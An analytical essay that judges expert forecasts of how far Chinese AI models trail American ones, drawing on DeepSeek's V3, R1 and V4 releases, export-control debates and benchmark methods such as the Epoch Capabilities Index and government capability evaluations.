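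*Will Trump Tip the AI Race in China's Favor*, a June 2025 opinion essay in The Wire China, noted that Chinese online platforms and social media companies had caught up with their American peers and then surpassed them. It judged the same "likely to happen again" in AI but set no deadline. The comparison is loose, since building a popular app never depended on chips that Washington could withhold.

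In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, delivered on April 16, Chan (2026) gave an estimate of "several months or more" and forecast that export controls could slow China in the near term but were "unlikely to halt China's AI progress in the long run." The long-run part was an easy forecast to get right, because hardly anyone claimed that the controls would halt progress altogether.

Graylin's Asia Society essay, which put the gap at two to three months, appeared the same spring, but he did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Part of the evidence in the essay is that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese that April. He attributed this partly to low prices, and a cheap model can be popular without being the best. He also compared capability more directly, writing that the Chinese models released around the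 Lunar New Year had come within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

Graylin presented the figure as the latest step in a long narrowing of the gap, but in January 2025 he and Triolo had written that the gap had essentially disappeared. If both estimates were accurate, the gap had widened in the 15 months between them. He may have used a different measure the second time, or overstated how far the gap had closed the first time in the excitement over DeepSeek.

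He also predicted that rivals "can and will replicate" AGI, whoever builds it first, because advantages in software are temporary. His recent example was Anthropic's Mythos, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched in hacking skill. But both companies are American and neither lacks chips, so the example is weak evidence of how fast a Chinese company could do the same.

### The forecasters' labels

The people who warned that Chinese AI was underrated had less in common than the warning suggests.

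| Forecaster | China specialist? | Race critic? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo (Triolo and Schaefer; Graylin and Triolo) | Yes: led China and technology policy at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge | Yes |
| Kendra Schaefer (Triolo and Schaefer) | Yes: partner at Trivium China, a consultancy in Beijing | Unclear |
| Hodan Omaar (ITIF) | No: technology-policy analyst who interviewed experts on China | No |
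| Kevin Xu (Xu) | Unclear: writes on AI and cloud computing | Unclear |
| ChinaTalk | Yes: translates and analyzes Chinese sources | Unclear |
| Gregory Allen (CSIS) | No: technology and defense analyst | No |
| Lennart Heim (Heim) | No: specialist in computing power | No |
| Recorded Future | Yes: its analysts used many Chinese-language documents | No |
| Kyle Chan (Chan) | Yes | Yes |
| Alvin Graylin (Graylin) | Yes | Yes |

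Allen and Heim made the two most quotable forecasts of 2025, and neither is a China specialist. In testimony published as CSIS's *DeepSeek*, Allen described his main professional background as corporate strategy in technology-driven industries, followed by three years at the Defense Department's AI center. His report on DeepSeek shows that someone with this background can have good sources on Chinese chipmaking, but its success or failure as a forecast is weak evidence of the value of reading Chinese or living in China.

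Several of those who warned against underestimating Chinese AI also want the United States to race. Allen wrote that export controls had given the United States time "to win the race to AGI" and to turn the victory into a more durable advantage. Omaar recommended more investment and faster adoption so that America could stay ahead. They treat China's closeness as a reason to hurry, whereas Graylin and Triolo argued that it made hurrying futile. Heim falls between these positions. He played down parity on benchmarks but thought America's advantage in computing power would compound into a broader economic one, so he does not count as a race critic.

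### How much easier the later forecasts were

In spring 2024, predicting a close contest meant disagreeing with prominent people in the Chinese industry. In April, Alibaba's co-founder Joe Tsai said that Chinese AI companies were two years behind their American rivals, as Triolo and Schaefer reported. A month later, the media entrepreneur Zhao Hejuan warned that the release of GPT-5 might leave China as much as ten years behind. Omaar's claim that China was catching up was a minority view at the time, though it was hard to prove wrong because it gave no date.

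The consensus was very different a year later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* (2025), a commentary from that March, said conventional wisdom had recently put China years behind. Most experts its author spoke to now believed China was six to nine months behind at most, "if at all." Ten days later, Tech Wire Asia's *AI race intensifies* (2025) reported that Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI, thought the gap had shrunk to "probably three months." David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who firmly believes the two countries are in an AI race, told Fox Business that since DeepSeek the American lead was perhaps three to six months.

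Recorded Future's estimate of three to six months, published that May, was therefore close to what well-informed people already thought. It was useful as a measurement but did not require much foresight. Allen's limit of a year or two was even safer, because the lead would have had to grow well beyond 14 months, the largest gap in Epoch AI's record, to clearly exceed it.

Heim's forecast was riskier. He predicted that the gap would close within eight months, though the smallest gap in Epoch AI's record is four months. His forecast would have been bolder a year earlier, when Tsai put the gap at two years. By April 2025, a few commentators already thought the gap had closed.

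Allen argued in his CSIS report that it is easier to predict how fast AI will improve than who will make the improvements. DeepSeek's low costs followed a trend that researchers knew well, he wrote, and the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory achieved them. By his account, few people in the West other than "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of DeepSeek in September 2024. Triolo and Schaefer counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models that summer, so forecasters had many to choose from.

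ChinaTalk's choice was difficult, but there was public evidence to support it. By November DeepSeek had forced much larger companies to cut their prices, and the interview that ChinaTalk translated quotes the chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, as saying that the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Much of the detail was in Chinese, so someone who followed Chinese sources closely had a real advantage in spotting DeepSeek that autumn. The advantage was much smaller after January, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

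## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test of the forecasts

DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025, each with a technical report and downloadable weights. The two releases are a fair test of predictions from 2023 and most of 2024, when hardly anyone outside the company could have known what was coming. DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, is a similar test for predictions from early 2025.

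### How DeepSeek built V3

V3 is a general-purpose language model like OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about an eighteenth, for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles at each step. In this design, called a mixture of experts, much of the model consists of many small networks, the "experts," and a router sends each token to the few experts that score highest for it. The other experts are not used for that token, so V3 can have the capacity of a very large model while using a small share of its parameters at each step.

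Routers tend to overuse a few experts. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's routing score, which affected only the choice of experts. After every training step, it lowered this number slightly for overused experts and raised it for underused ones. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones.

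DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, which are among the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China. The main stage of training took less than two months, and all the stages together took 2.788 million chip-hours.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied those chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. The number became famous a month later, when investors worried that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day.

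The figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips and building a data center. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the figure presumably excludes the cost of developing that model.

Mok, a researcher at Stanford, collected much larger estimates in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Unnamed experts told Reuters that DeepSeek's investment in chips could have exceeded $1 billion, and an industry source told Wired that the company had probably used around 50,000 Nvidia chips. Mok found no substantial evidence against DeepSeek's own figure but thought the company had chosen an accounting method that made it look as economical as possible. Mok's estimates also have problems, since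 they price 50,000 H800s at $50 million, or $1,000 each, but the older A100 at about $8,000.

The large and small figures can both be right, because a company can own a billion dollars' worth of chips and use a few million dollars' worth of their time on one training run. A rough calculation supports the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 trillion trillion operations for V3. Over the chip-hours reported for the main training stage, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. An H800 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit, so DeepSeek would not have needed implausibly efficient chips.

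DeepSeek's $5.6 million should therefore be compared with the cost of other companies' final training runs, not their total spending. Meta used more than 16,000 chips to train its latest model at the time, about eight times as many as DeepSeek. Some people that week compared the $5.6 million with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned to spend on data centers, which makes little sense.

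### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report training the base version of V3 on problems whose answers a computer can check. A program compared the model's final answers to math problems with the correct ones and ran its code for programming problems on a set of tests. The model attempted each problem 16 times and received a reward for a correct answer in the required format, whatever reasoning led to it.

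The training method compares the model's 16 attempts at each problem. It gives each attempt an "advantage" of (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the average reward of all 16 attempts and *s* is the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose four attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the model to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

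This was enough to produce R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers and recheck its work. But its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1 usable, the team added about 800,000 training examples and further rounds of this reward-based training, known as reinforcement learning. They put the cost of R1, on top of V3, at $294,000.

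### How the models compared with OpenAI's

Guo and colleagues give these scores. All are percentages except the programming rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.2 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
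| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 759 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Editing code (Aider Polyglot) | 16.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on every test here except short factual questions. But DeepSeek compared it with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated twice by the time V3 came out. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat V3 on graduate-level science (65.0) and on fixing software (50.8).

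R1 and o1 scored almost the same in math and competitive programming, but o1 scored higher in science and code editing and much higher in recalling facts. The o1 scores come from OpenAI's own reports because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested their models under different conditions.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and the full model on December 5. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 in November, only about two months after OpenAI's preview. The full R1 came a little over four months after the o1 preview and six and a half weeks after the full o1. V3, by comparison, overtook the original GPT-4o seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release.

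### Months behind, but not level

Gaps this short mean China was not years behind in January 2025. Like R1, V3 was only months behind, and it was an ordinary language model made with methods that had been around for years. Brundage's argument that the first reasoning models were unusually easy to copy therefore does not explain V3's short gap.

Another objection is that DeepSeek's tests may have overstated its models' ability. Guo and colleagues removed text that matched test questions from the training data, but they acknowledged that the filter could miss paraphrases. AIME 2024 was held early that year and V3's training data runs to July, so R1 could have benefited from discussions of the problems. Two other results make it unlikely that leaked questions explain most of R1's success. On a Chinese math competition held after July, R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 67.6% for o1-mini, a smaller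 version of o1. Four days after its release, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on blind votes, after correction for length and formatting.

The skeptics of 2023 are easier to defend, because they were estimating the gap that year. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, noted that DeepSeek had caught up with o1 far faster than Chinese companies had caught up with American models in previous years. If so, the lag was longer in those years.

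R1 didn't show that China had drawn level, either. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out, and early reports suggested that o3 was far better than o1. Most of the forecasts were about capability, so R1 should be compared with o3, even though the full o3 wasn't released until April 2025 and anybody could download R1 in January. Comparing only the models that people could use at the time is sensible for judging products.

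### Whether R1 showed that export controls had failed

Many commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that the export controls didn't work. In the Q&A *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy replied that DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while selling them to China was still legal. The rules did not cover the H800 until October 2023. Lennart Heim made a similar point in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview that apparently predates R1. He said the original rules were flawed and that the United States had lost a year because of the mistake.

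This defense shows that the stricter rules had not yet been properly tested, but it doesn't apply to the original rules, which were in force when DeepSeek was buying chips. Winter-Levy conceded that R1 cast doubt on the most optimistic hope for the controls, that they could stop China from training any highly capable model. He thought the controls could still slow China's use of AI across its economy and military, because serving billions of users takes far more chips than training one model.

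Some people went further and argued that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become efficient. Sheehan thought DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls. But Liang Wenfeng named access to chips as DeepSeek's main problem, and efficient methods help most when a developer also has plenty of computing power. American companies could read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on larger clusters.

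It's less clear how short of chips China as a whole was. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry who joined Heim for the ChinaTalk interview, pointed out that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. That could mean that China had enough chips, or that few Chinese companies wanted to rent them.

### How specialists reacted in early 2025

Most specialists told their readers to be impressed but not to panic. Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry, considered R1 roughly as good as o1. He said the next test was whether DeepSeek could match o3, and that "the clock is ticking." Toner knew of nobody in China who had matched o3 by that September.

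On ChinaTalk, Kevin Xu warned against treating DeepSeek as typical of China. Because it was backed by a hedge fund, it had its own data center and no pressure to make money, unlike almost all other Chinese AI companies. Xu also believed that Chinese laboratories would have made much more progress without the export controls. He may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

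*DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction* collects the views of several fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Rush Doshi, who directs its China strategy program, divided commentators into "downplayers," who thought DeepSeek had secretly used more chips than it could admit to, and "hypers," who thought it had shown that a clever laboratory could manage without the extra chips. Doshi took neither side but thought DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes that Washington could close. Michael Horowitz, another fellow, judged that American companies were still ahead but that being first might bring only a limited advantage with this generation of models.

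In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for the London defense think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts argued that R1 was not a Sputnik moment, because the Soviet satellite had put the United States behind and R1 had not. Roberts predicted that China was unlikely to surpass the United States in advanced AI "in the medium term," provided that bigger models trained with more computing power kept getting better. The forecast has no date, but it implies that the United States would keep its lead for at least a few years.

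These people mostly described other people's surprise rather than their own. Heim said that "many were taken by surprise" by DeepSeek's progress. Roberts wrote that skeptics had learned not to write China off. Sheehan called DeepSeek's low use of computing power "perhaps most shocking" but did not say whether it had shocked him. Only Toner said that she had underestimated China, and not until that September. The others may not have been surprised. Xu had been writing about DeepSeek since at least New Year, and Heim knew that it had a large stock of chips.

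### DeepSeek-V4 as a second test

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, and both its parameter count and its training data are more than twice those of V3. V4 can process a million tokens at once, roughly the length of several long novels. At that length, it needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2.

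*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, estimates that DeepSeek trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months." The estimate is based on standard reasoning tests, where V4-Pro did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On agent tasks, in which a model carries out a long job with software tools, V4-Pro performed close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in DeepSeek's internal tests. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all came out in November or December 2025, so these comparisons imply a gap of about five months.

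The true gap may well have been larger. DeepSeek did not compare V4 with the two strongest American models announced that April, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. It was also looking for investors that month, so it had little reason to exaggerate its weakness. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap "feels further" than three to six months.

The editors also explained why V4 had taken so long. Chinese journalists reported that a training run had failed in mid-2025 and that DeepSeek had lost time adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Several important researchers had left for other companies. DeepSeek admitted that it had too few advanced chips to offer V4-Pro to everyone who wanted it. The editors concluded that Chinese models would "fall further and further behind." They gave no date, and scaling01's estimate for Kimi-K3 three months later was early evidence against their forecast.

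In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, three fellows assessed the release. All thought the United States was still ahead, but they disagreed about why and how much it mattered.

Chris McGuire, who works on China and technology, saw V4 as evidence that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working. He put the lead at about seven months and thought it might be growing, because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. He predicted that the United States could build a lead "measured in years, not months" if Washington closed the remaining loopholes.

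But a steady lead is weak evidence that the controls work. McGuire's figure equals Epoch AI's average since 2023, so the lead seems to have changed little. The controls may have held back a Chinese industry that would otherwise have caught up, or they may have made little difference. McGuire argued that China had stayed so close partly by cheating. American officials said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and McGuire noted that DeepSeek had named its chips in the V3 report but did not name them for V4. If the officials are right, V4 provides little evidence of what DeepSeek could do under controls that nobody evades.

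Horowitz thought the size of the gap was the wrong thing to worry about, because a good model that many people use can bring a country more power than a slightly better one that few can afford. V4 was open and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. His claim is about diffusion, so it isn't scored here, but it follows from his view in January 2025 that being first brought only a limited advantage.

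Jessica Brandt called V4 an incremental advance over other Chinese models and also put the American lead at about seven months. She attributed part of V4's ability to distillation from American models and wanted sanctions on companies that practiced it. Her figure and McGuire's should not count as independent measurements, since both cited earlier estimates, quite possibly the same one.

### Verdicts

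The three releases settle several of the forecasts and estimates, at least up to April 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | China was not "poised to surge ahead" | Held, if it means taking the lead |
| Ding, September 2023 | The American lead "should endure" | Held so far |
| Triolo and Schaefer, June 2024 | Chinese models would compare better with the leaders by March 2025 | Held |
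| Triolo and Schaefer, June 2024 | Chinese developers would stay competitive mainly by building on foreign open models | Partly held |
| Toner, September 2024 | China was "far from being poised to overtake" the United States | Held |
| ChinaTalk, November 2024 | DeepSeek was "the Chinese AI lab to watch" | Held |
| Graylin and Triolo, January 2025 | The gap had "essentially disappeared" | Partly held |
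| Allen, March 2025 | The US could not count on a lead of more than "a year or two" | Held so far |
| Heim, April 2025 | China would probably match American models in 2025 | Failed |
| Chan, April 2026 | China lagged by "several months or more" | Held |

The skeptics' forecasts proved correct largely because they ruled out only a Chinese lead. Anyone who relied on them in 2024 would still have been badly unprepared for R1. The table omits the "years, not months" estimate, which was for June 2023.

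Triolo and Schaefer were right that many Chinese companies built on Meta's models, but the one that caught up with OpenAI, DeepSeek, designed and trained its own. ChinaTalk's forecast, which came true within two months, was the most impressive of the correct ones.

Graylin and Triolo's estimate was nearly right for math and programming, where R1 had almost equaled the best model on sale. It was wrong for factual knowledge and did not account for o3.

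Heim was wrong about the date, but much closer than anyone who still expected a lag of years. DeepSeek itself described V4 as about level with American models from late 2025, and McGuire thought it was probably the strongest Chinese model in April 2026, if only narrowly. The Chinese models available in December 2025 were presumably weaker than V4, so they can't have matched the best American models of that month.

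This evidence doesn't settle Xu's October 2024 prediction that the gap would widen in 2026. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and V4 was about five months behind by DeepSeek's estimate and seven by McGuire's. These lags are too close together, and the methods used to measure them too different, to tell whether the gap had grown.

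## What benchmarks show about the gap

Showing whether the gap has grown requires measuring many models in the same way over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes closest to this, and Epoch AI publishes enough of its data for outsiders to recheck several of the specialists' estimates. By other measures from 2026, leading Chinese models are six weeks to eight months behind. These measures differ partly because they test different skills and partly because they calculate the lag differently.

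### How test scores become months

Benchmark scores are hard to compare across years because developers move on to a harder test once most new models score close to 100%, and few people run old models on the new test. The ECI addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that rates students and exam questions on the same scale.

Each AI model has one unknown number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *k*. A logistic (S-shaped) curve links them to the score that the model should get:

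expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73%, and one with a capability of 170 should score 88%. If the slope were 0.2, the model at 160 would score 88%, so a steeper slope separates similar models more sharply. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all recorded scores. As scaling01 explains, a model doesn't need a score on every test, and Epoch relies less on weighting tests by hand.

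Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The other scores are uncertain by several points and shift a little whenever Epoch adds results. A single score also hides differences between skills, such as when a model is very good at coding but poor at mathematics.

One way to turn a Chinese model's score into a lag is to find the last leading American model that scored lower and the first that scored higher. The lag is at most the time between the first of those releases and the Chinese model's, and at least the time between the second and the Chinese model's. This method uses only real models, but the result depends on when companies happened to release them. The other way is to draw a line through the scores of successive American leaders and measure the lag from the date the line reached the Chinese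 score. This reduces the effect of release timing but can also hide a real change in the pace of progress.

With either method, the lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about six ECI points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 a year afterward. A one-point gap therefore meant a lag of about two months in the earlier period and less than four weeks in the later one. Chinese models' lag in months could have fallen by more than half even if they had stayed the same number of points behind.

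### GPT-4 and "years, not months"

Epoch AI's seven-month average lag is based on data through December 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score so far and looked up when the leading American model had last been at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was 14 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model matched it until May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 to GPT-4's 125.8. The shortest lag, four months, fits the interval between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

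The one-point allowance matters for GPT-4. On the scores Epoch used in September 2026, DeepSeek-V2 was 1.6 points short. The first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 outright was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, 18 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch's margin of error for GPT-4 spans about nine points, so the data can't show which of the two dates is better.

Both figures are well below the "at least two or three years" that Toner, Xiao and Ding reported in June 2023. But like Ding's figure for GPT-3, they measure how long Chinese models took to catch up, not the size of the lag in June 2023. Epoch's data can't show that lag directly because the index starts with models from January 2023. The best Chinese model it covers from June 2023 scored 98, against GPT-4's 126. Finding out when American models reached 98 would require scores for older models such as GPT-3, which the index leaves out.

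The closest usable comparison is from five months later, in November 2023, when the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B. It scored 117, while versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family behind the original ChatGPT, scored between 113 and 118. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, so China was by then about a year behind. If it had been three years behind in June, Chinese laboratories would have had to make up two years in five months. They were releasing models quickly, so some rapid catching up is plausible, but the article's estimate was probably too high. Ding's other figure, one and a half to two years for GPT-3, fits this evidence better.

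The 14 months DeepSeek took to reach GPT-4 also make the gap look larger than it was, because American scores had barely risen in the year before DeepSeek-V2 came out. The best American model on the index at that point, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, was only three points ahead of DeepSeek-V2.

### How long each American model stayed ahead

Epoch's September 2026 scores also show how long Chinese companies took to match a series of leading American models. In the table, a Chinese model matches an American one only if it scored at least as high, with no one-point allowance.

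| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi-K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 months |
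| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi-K3 | July 2026 | 5 months |

R1 was an exception. It quickly passed o1-mini, but it scored three points below the full o1 on the ECI, although the two had looked almost equal on many tests DeepSeek reported. Chinese companies did not match o1 until July 2025 or o3 until January 2026, 13 months after OpenAI announced it. This supports Brundage's argument that the first reasoning models were unusually easy to reproduce. Sheehan had asked how long DeepSeek would need to match o3, but it was Moonshot that first did so, after those 13 months.

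The waits have shortened since, but the last rows may slightly understate them. The table can include only American models that a Chinese model has matched, so the longest recent waits are missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, was still unmatched when the data ended in mid-August, more than five months later.

### Six weeks or five months behind: Kimi-K3

Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 on July 16, 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Kimi-K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building web pages) on the voting site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. It also placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking.

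On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi-K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older. That puts the lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months, and scaling01 estimated it at about 1.5. When scaling01 compared trend lines for Chinese and US models, the lag was 2.9 months, because Kimi-K3 had scored well above earlier Chinese models and a single jump has less effect on a trend line.

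On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Kimi-K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, released February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released March 5, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi-K3. Epoch later measured 157.3, which is still between the two models, so the range stays the same. Epoch's trend line for the frontier reached that level around February 10, five months before Kimi-K3's release. scaling01 also compared national trend lines and got a lag of six months.

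Both indexes put Kimi-K3 very close to Opus 4.8, a little above it on one and less than half a point below it on the other. On the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 4.8 was at the American frontier when it came out in late May, but on the ECI, OpenAI had already passed that level in March. Much of the difference between a six-week gap and a five-month gap therefore comes from how the indexes rank American models against one another.

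The choice of tests explains the different rankings. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI gives more credit for hard problems of other kinds. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi-K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. The shorter lag is a sensible guide for a company choosing a coding assistant, but the longer one is probably better for judging which country will automate scientific research first.

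Neither figure is precise. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi-K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Epoch's trend line passed those two scores in early December 2025 and mid-April 2026, so the lag could be about three to seven months even if the line is exactly right. The difference between a four-month and a six-month estimate therefore means little for a single model.

The forward-looking gap of 11 months is a projection. Epoch had no score for Claude Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures and got 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. This gap is larger than the backward-looking one because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date and because scaling01's Chinese line climbs no faster than the American one. Lines for Moonshot and Zhipu alone, which climb faster, gave just under nine months.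 All these projections used the preliminary score for Kimi-K3. Epoch's later score was nearly two points higher, or about seven weeks of progress at the frontier, so the forward-looking gap may be somewhat shorter.

### The US government's tests

The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Chinese models, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. Two months later, CAISI called Kimi-K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the American leaders.

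CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek-V4, published on May 1, estimated the lag at about eight months. CAISI's statistical model is similar to the ECI's, but it has no slopes and applies to individual tasks. An AI model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts capability into a rating on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

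V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 scored similarly on well-known public tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. V4-Pro scored much lower than GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges (32% against 71%), a private test of translating software between programming languages (44% against 78%) and a partly private set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%).

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro appeared to match Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap, three to six months, is between those two figures.

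CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. These steps weaken the case that CAISI favored American companies, which readers might suspect because it belongs to the department that runs the export controls and the White House's *AI Action Plan* directed it to evaluate Chinese models. The ECI also weakens that case, because it places V4-Pro slightly further behind than CAISI did. It gives the model 149.2, a level that Epoch's trend line had reached nine months earlier.

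Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, released four days before V4-Pro, scored higher on the ECI, at 151.0. The American models with the closest scores were five and six and a half months older than Kimi-K2.6. In July, CAISI (2026) judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months.

Hacking skill gets separate attention because it has military and criminal uses. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) as finding that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed like American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a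 long attack.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint British and American tests of Kimi-K3. In one, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi-K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. In another, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi-K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these scores measure what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them. The assessment doesn't estimate the gap in months, but its results suggest that Kimi-K3 had not erased the American lead.

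### What a gap of 2.7% means

According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Stanford University's annual survey put the performance gap at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

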